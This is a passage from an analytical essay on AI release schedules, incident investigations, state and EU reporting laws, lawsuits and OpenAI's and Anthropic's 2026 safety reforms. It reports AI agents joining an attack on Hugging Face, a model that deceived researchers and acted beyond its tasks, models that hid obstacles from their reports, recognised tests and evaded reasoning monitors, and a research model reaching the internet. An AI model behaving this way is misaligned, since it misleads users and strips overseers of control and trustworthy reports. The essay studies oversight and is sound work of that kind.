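METR's investigation was valuable for its own purpose. It found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. METR also stated that its report disclosed every redaction by OpenAI that was important to the report's conclusions.

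But the researchers could not have settled whether a deadline mattered, because their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and METR studied what the agents did next rather than why managers had approved the restart.

METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its claims and conclusions. The Columbia board had less reason to worry about future access, since NASA's emergency plan already provided for an outside board after a serious accident.

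METR has since called for broader independent investigations, which it says could take weeks or months. The root-cause questions reported by The Decoder are about which training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. To study schedule pressure, investigators would also need to ask who approved the tests, who objected and what managers replied.

The board's method for getting such answers would be hard to copy at a private company. The board let witnesses speak confidentially and not under oath, because people who have made mistakes or know of negligence may fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted. Only the board's members and a few support staff could see the statements, and the board left questions of personal blame to NASA and Congress. Workers at an AI company might speak as freely under similar terms, but an investigator's promise might not keep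 their statements out of a lawsuit, so the workers would probably need legal protection first.

Confidentiality also has a drawback, because readers of the board's report can't identify the employees who complained about the date, just as newspaper readers can't identify OpenAI's anonymous staff. The board's account is stronger than the newspaper accounts mainly because its investigators could compare hundreds of interviews with documents from the time.

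### What reporting laws and lawsuits could bring out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fast reports help officials limit the damage, but they are unlikely to explain managers' decisions. OpenAI published its technical report more than five weeks after it connected the Hugging Face attack with its own models.

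SB 53 also requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework, and bars them from making misleading statements about doing so (Fortune, 2026). This part of the law may be more useful, because a published framework can serve as a rough test plan. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3 Codex without following its framework. That dispute was about safety commitments rather than a date, but a regulator who finds that a company skipped a promised check can ask whether the schedule was the reason. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may have messages that show whether it was.

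The law only requires the frameworks to cover catastrophic risks, so a company could follow its framework fully and still rush out a chatbot that flatters people.

Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because these audits don't have to follow a failure, they could also cover rushed launches that went well. If auditors recorded the planned and actual testing time for every launch, they could begin to supply the comparison that post-incident reviews lack. Whether they can will depend on how the state defines the audit and what records companies have to keep.

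Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack never did. OpenAI might still have had to report the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did sell. The rule covers the models with the clearest launch dates but may miss failures during the research before a launch.

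Subpoenas can produce more direct evidence of how decisions were made. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. The commission had already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It could ask executives directly, under oath, about a refused request for a delay. But it is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it has most reason to ask about a deadline if the company told customers that it had completed a check.

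States have also pressed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a demand from 15 states, which also told the company to preserve its documents. This may matter because routine deletion could otherwise destroy chat messages about deadlines. Alabama sent a subpoena in August. California served one at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

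California's complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports Pusateri's objection that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

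If the state's account is right, its lawyers wrote the complaint without internal calendars or executives' emails. They make their allegations "based on information and belief", which in law means that they believe the facts but do not claim to know them first-hand. For now, the complaint's passage about OpenAI's culture is therefore weak evidence of schedule pressure, even though it comes from a state government.

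The lawsuit could produce better evidence if a judge orders OpenAI to hand over its records. But California may not need to prove that OpenAI rushed. The state argues that the company misled people about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from those practices. California could try to prove that the safeguards were inadequate without explaining why executives had not improved them. A settlement could also keep the emails and test plans from becoming public.

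## What companies changed and whether the changes held

Most companies that reviewed a failure also promised to change how they test or approve releases. Some of these changes soon proved insufficient. xAI's stricter review of prompt changes did not prevent Grok's antisemitic posts two months later. Outsiders may never learn why a company approved a faulty launch, but they can see how it handles later ones. The most useful evidence comes from launches where keeping a promise would have meant missing a deadline.

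A reform can give testers more time, add a test, or give someone the power to stop a launch. Each helps less than one might expect without the others. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that testers have time to finish, a 50% chance that their tests cover the fault, and a 50% chance that managers act on the result. Then

chance of stopping a faulty launch = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

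Raising any one of these figures to 90% raises the result only to 22.5%. Raising all of them to 90% gives 73%.

| Company and date | Change | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2024 | Better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming | Tests |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Sycophancy tests and an optional early trial | Tests |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Power to stop |
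| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two-week pause in some training | Time |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Faster alerts about what models do in training | Tests |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Written safety arguments and a review before each stage | Tests and power to stop |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delay of at least six weeks before training its next model | Time |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 14-day wait before using a new model for some research | Time |

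### Google's memo and its next launches

In late February 2024, days after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, Sundar Pichai sent staff a memo that Semafor published. He called Gemini's errors unacceptable and promised structural changes, better launch processes, and more thorough evaluations and red teaming. Google reportedly also added 15 trust and safety positions. More reviewers can do more work before a fixed launch date, but they can't stop a launch without the authority to do so, and the memo didn't mention that authority.

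Google took six months to bring the faulty feature back, which gave its engineers time to repair it, but its next big launch also went badly. In May 2024, at its annual developer conference, Google announced that everyone in the United States would get AI Overviews, which puts AI-written summaries above search results. Within days, users shared summaries that advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Liz Reid, who ran Google Search, wrote in *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) that the company had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on typical searches and tried it on a share of live traffic. Google then made more than a dozen technical changes and showed the summaries less often for some kinds of search.

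If Reid's account is right, Google kept its promise about red teaming and still missed the fault. Typical searches don't include questions about how many rocks to eat, just as Microsoft's user studies of Tay didn't include people trying to make it praise Hitler. The conference fixed the launch date, but no testers seem to have said publicly that they asked for more time.

A year later, Google was late with its safety documents. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested and red-teamed the model but had not published a card because the release was "experimental". It had called Bard an experiment too. The label is hard to accept as a reason for having no card, because Google soon offered the model to all users of the Gemini app.

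Google published the model card three weeks after it released Gemini, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. Anyone deciding whether to rely on Gemini during those weeks had to do so without a report. The delay shows that Google let documentation wait once the model was ready, but not that it shortened any test.

### OpenAI's promises of 2024 and 2025

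After the Washington Post reported on the one-week test of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later, some o3 testers had less than a week, though METR had 15 days. OpenAI had never said how much time it would allow, so the promise was almost impossible to check.

OpenAI made more specific promises after its sycophantic update of April 2025. It said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop the launch. It committed to blocking a launch if testers' impressions were poor, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and "in some cases" offer an alpha phase, an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback. It also planned to announce even subtle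 updates and list their known limitations.

With these changes, the company neither gave testers more time nor named anyone who could refuse a launch. It had accepted that a doubt could block a release, but someone still had to decide whether a particular doubt was serious enough to do so.

OpenAI kept the promise about sycophancy tests. Its system card for GPT-5, released that August, reported a score of 0.052 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. The company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the improvement partly reflected training on the same kind of measure. Training and testing had also shared a measure in April, when both rewarded answers that users liked, but the new measure targeted sycophancy itself.

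It's harder to tell whether testers' impressions now carry more weight. The best test would be another case like April 2025, when the figures were good but testers were uneasy, and none has become public since. If OpenAI had stopped a launch in such a case, outsiders might never have heard of it. The promise of an alpha phase is also hard to judge, because OpenAI promised one only "in some cases", so a launch without one would hardly break the promise.

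In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It was the model's second delay that summer. In a post quoted in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. OpenAI released the model at the start of August, about three weeks late.

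The new rules on behaviour may have had little to do with the delay. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports Altman's concern that the company could not take back the model's weights after releasing them. OpenAI had undone most of the sycophantic update in a day, but it could not roll back an open-weight model, so it had more reason to wait.

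### An exception for rivals

In April 2025, shortly before the sycophantic update, OpenAI had revised its *Preparedness Framework* in a way that could weaken its safeguards. The new version said the company might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

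A reasonable argument for the exception is that withholding a dangerous ability that is already on sale elsewhere may protect nobody, while the more careful company loses customers. But the exception applies just when a rival's launch has put the company under the most pressure, and the executives who would judge whether the risks had changed are also the ones who would want to respond. The strongest safeguard in the clause is the promise of a public announcement, which would let outsiders challenge the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment so far.

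Anthropic reached a similar position from a stricter starting point. It had committed to pausing training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now argues in its policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weak safeguards carried on.

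By early 2026, the safety policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic took their rivals' conduct into account. Both companies still slowed down later that year, OpenAI in the summer and Anthropic in November.

### A month's delay for GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model at that level can attack well-protected systems in new ways when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security around the model and tested its safeguards more heavily. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its cyberattack capabilities.

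OpenAI was following a written rule here. Under its April 2025 framework, a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. The rule had existed for more than a year before any model triggered it, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra qualified.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

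The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Because the company had not announced a launch date, outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay, and OpenAI did not have to break a public promise to customers. The safety tests seem to have affected how OpenAI released the model at least as much as when. Restricting the riskiest abilities let the company sell the rest, as Google could have done by launching its image generator without the ability to depict people.

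### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest test of OpenAI's reforms because its launch was close. OpenAI cancelled the release, planned for October, on 28 September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing The Wall Street Journal. It was worse on deception and on acting without permission than the model OpenAI was already selling.

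Before May 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. Sixteen months after promising to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, it scrapped a flagship model partly for that reason. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times' report that the model had not met safety standards. This is good evidence that the promise had changed something. But customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or opens apps without asking, so the faults may also have made the model worse to use. Business and safety staff may therefore have agreed on cancelling it.

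Cancelling was also easier than it would have been a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers were not waiting for it to replace an ageing product. The decision would have been much harder for a company that had gone six months without a release and had a rival ahead of it. OpenAI was also under unusual public pressure that week.

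Critics feared that safety staff would lose the power to delay a product when OpenAI merged them into research that July. Two months later Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model had fallen short. The merger did not prevent OpenAI from cancelling the launch, and it may have helped if safety staff saw the results earlier. But nobody has published an account of the decision, so Jain may have persuaded colleagues to cancel or may only have announced what everyone already agreed.

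### The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol in November 2026. The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

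OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the weaker results. But a model that finishes a report without mentioning that it couldn't open the data is misleading its user, which sounds like the deception or unreliability that the company had promised to treat as launch-blocking. OpenAI could reply that the new instructions resolved the problem. That defence works for Codex users, but it's weaker for customers who run the model in other software, unless they get the same instructions.

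OpenAI seems to have judged GPT-6.2 Astra partly by comparing it with the model it was already selling. This is a natural standard, because refusing a slightly better model leaves people using a slightly worse one. It also allows a slow decline. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company accepts a model that hides obstacles up to 10% more often than its predecessor, provided it does better elsewhere. After six such releases, the rate could be

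1.1⁶ = 1.77

times the original, a rise of 77%, although no single launch looked bad. Companies now sometimes make six releases in a matter of months. A fixed limit on each kind of fault would prevent this.

A further result makes the test scores harder to interpret. The system card found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and never mistakes real work for one, then

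real rate of misbehaviour = measured rate / share of tests it does not recognise

A model can match its predecessor's test score and still be less trustworthy if it recognises more of the tests and behaves well in those. Suppose two models both misbehave in 6% of tests, but never in tests they recognise. If the older one recognises 20% of the tests, its real rate of misbehaviour is 7.5%. If the newer one recognises 40%, its real rate is 10%. These figures are made up, and a model may behave no differently when it suspects a test.

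Running the same tests for longer would not help much if the model can tell them from real work. Testers need more realistic scenarios that the model can't tell from real work, or ways to study its behaviour in real use. OpenAI had about six weeks between cancelling one model and releasing the next, and the public record doesn't show how much of that time it spent on new tests.

### The pauses in training

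OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns through trial, error and feedback) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

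According to SmarterX, OpenAI also planned to expand its monitoring so that it could raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the total supply of computing power were fixed, a job that took 30 days would take 36.

When two employees complained earlier about weak monitoring, executives cited the release schedule. The company has now accepted that monitoring will make every training run slower or more expensive. It did so only after its agents had attacked another company, but a permanent change is harder to dismiss as publicity than a two-week pause.

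Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The new safeguards soon had a setback when a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In one incident after the Hugging Face attack, the monitoring system raised an alarm but nothing shut the model down, and people stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a former employee's essay. The response was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week after the break-in to start stopping its tests, but two and a half hours was still long enough for a capable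 model to do damage.

OpenAI's next changes addressed this weakness. By November it was training its frontier models without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central control can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop is probably more important, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and in past incidents people had spent most of the time noticing the problem or deciding what to do. The automatic stop doesn't require a person to do either, and it takes effect even if a team is waiting for the results.

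The pauses are weaker evidence about launch dates. OpenAI could still release Sol and Luna around the start of the September pause because both had already finished training. Stopping training mainly delays products that are still months away, and a company may be able to catch up before customers notice. OpenAI lost a product in October when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses may have set the company back too, but nobody outside it can tell which launch they delayed, if any.

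### Making the builders prove that a model is safe

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already rely on them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

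By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes two reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to the public. The first covers the period in which the Hugging Face attack occurred, when the old launch review did not apply.

Requiring a safety case could keep a tight deadline from favouring launch. Under the process OpenAI used for GPT-4o, the launch would go ahead as planned unless testers found something alarming, and they would find less if they ran out of time. With a safety case, the people who want to launch have to show that the model is safe. If they run out of time, their argument is incomplete and the launch should be delayed.

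Requiring a written case for launch works only if someone is willing to reject a weak one. People who want to launch will write the most persuasive document they can, and a reviewer with only two days to read it may accept claims they would question if they had two weeks. Deadline pressure can therefore affect the review too. A company could prevent this by setting a minimum review time and publishing how often its reviewers send a case back, though no such figures are public yet.

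The reviewer's authority also matters. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders could reject their safety advisers' recommendations. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on safety decisions, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI posed a serious risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

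Few reviewers could understand a safety case better, and a director doesn't depend on the head of research for a job. But a committee that meets occasionally can only reject what reaches it. Before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff and managers decided within hours or days to continue the tests and did not recognise those decisions as important. The new stages may bring more such decisions to the committee. OpenAI published its outline after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so outsiders can't yet point to a launch that clearly went through the whole process.

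The November post also covers how OpenAI will respond to and disclose incidents. Disclosure makes the company's other promises easier to check, though it doesn't give testers time or let anyone stop a launch. OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' behaviour by early October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). But California says the company refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. State laws now set time limits for reporting the most serious incidents, so OpenAI's own targets matter most for less serious ones.

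### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson thinks none of these rules fixes the underlying problem. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is needed, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

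Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His argument can hold even if the safeguards improve. If better tests halve the chance that a launch goes badly wrong, but each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm per launch rises by half.

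OpenAI's reforms fit his description. It added sycophancy tests after a sycophantic update, expanded its monitoring after an attack its monitors had not covered, and cut training off from the internet after a model had reached it. Each change was sensible but dealt mainly with the last failure. The best counterexample is Astra, which OpenAI slowed because of what the model might do, before it had done anything.

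Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that some faults are too rare for any test to find, and that public use reveals them. This argument is good when the fault is a chatbot flattering people, because the developer can replace the chatbot overnight. It's much weaker when an agent breaks into other companies' computers, because a rollback doesn't undo the break-in. Defenders and critics disagree mostly about how many future failures companies will be able to reverse.

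Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with layers of redundancy, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants companies to wait to build much more capable models until researchers find reliable ways to make models behave safely when nobody is watching. According to 华尔街见闻, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping planes or reactors safe, and staff were too rushed to consider major changes. He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside.

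He was responsible for 12 launch reports, so he was unusually well placed to see how the company made time for safety work. His complaint is about the general pace. The published accounts of his essay don't mention a particular test that OpenAI skipped to meet a date or a request for delay that it refused. Launches accelerated sharply, with at least three GPT-6 models released in September 2026 alone, although the average of twelve in three and a half years, or one every three and a half months, is not very fast.

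OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had recently done both. Robinson published his essay five days after the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and two days after a pause ended. He argued that OpenAI stopped after things had gone wrong, not that it never stopped.

News broke the same week that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, objected that outsiders could not judge the decision without knowing what kind of information was involved. No report has linked the dismissals to Robinson's departure or to a dispute about a launch. The dismissals may still have affected how safe staff felt raising objections, and a formal right to stop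 a launch is less useful if staff are afraid to use it.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research projects would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

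Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. If he is right, Anthropic has done roughly what Robinson asks for by making time before a failure instead of after one. Anthropic has also set a standard for its filters and left the date open, whereas OpenAI set a date for GPT-4o in 2024 and fitted the tests around it. However, Anthropic decides for itself when the filters are good enough, and a rival's launch could lead it to accept them sooner.

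In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the length of the delay. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues and its results will make the postponed training more productive. Another is that other developers keep working.

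A two-day postponement gives governments and the public almost no extra time to prepare for dangerous AI, but Anthropic's security staff still get six more weeks to work before the training begins. In February 2026 the company released Claude Opus 4.6 although Apollo Research had needed more time for a formal assessment. Six extra weeks between finishing the model and releasing it would probably have been enough for that assessment. A delay before training helps staff prepare tests and secure their computers, but they will still have to run the tests once the model exists, and a launch date could again limit the time they have to do so.

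The 14-day wait comes at a better point for this purpose, after the model exists and before researchers start to depend on it. It is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for outside evaluations. The company will understand the model no better after the wait if nobody uses it during that time. OpenAI learned in 2026 that limited use by staff revealed failures its tests had missed. Testers who give the model long, realistic tasks may find faults while the company can still easily keep it out of its research.

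Both companies still face a problem they had written into their policies: a company loses more by waiting when its competitors don't wait. OpenAI said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it has proposed rules for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking their systems past each agreed limit. The first check would look at how well people can monitor a model. If every leading company followed such rules, a manager could ask for another month without putting the company a month behind its competitors. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a company would have to do to pass.
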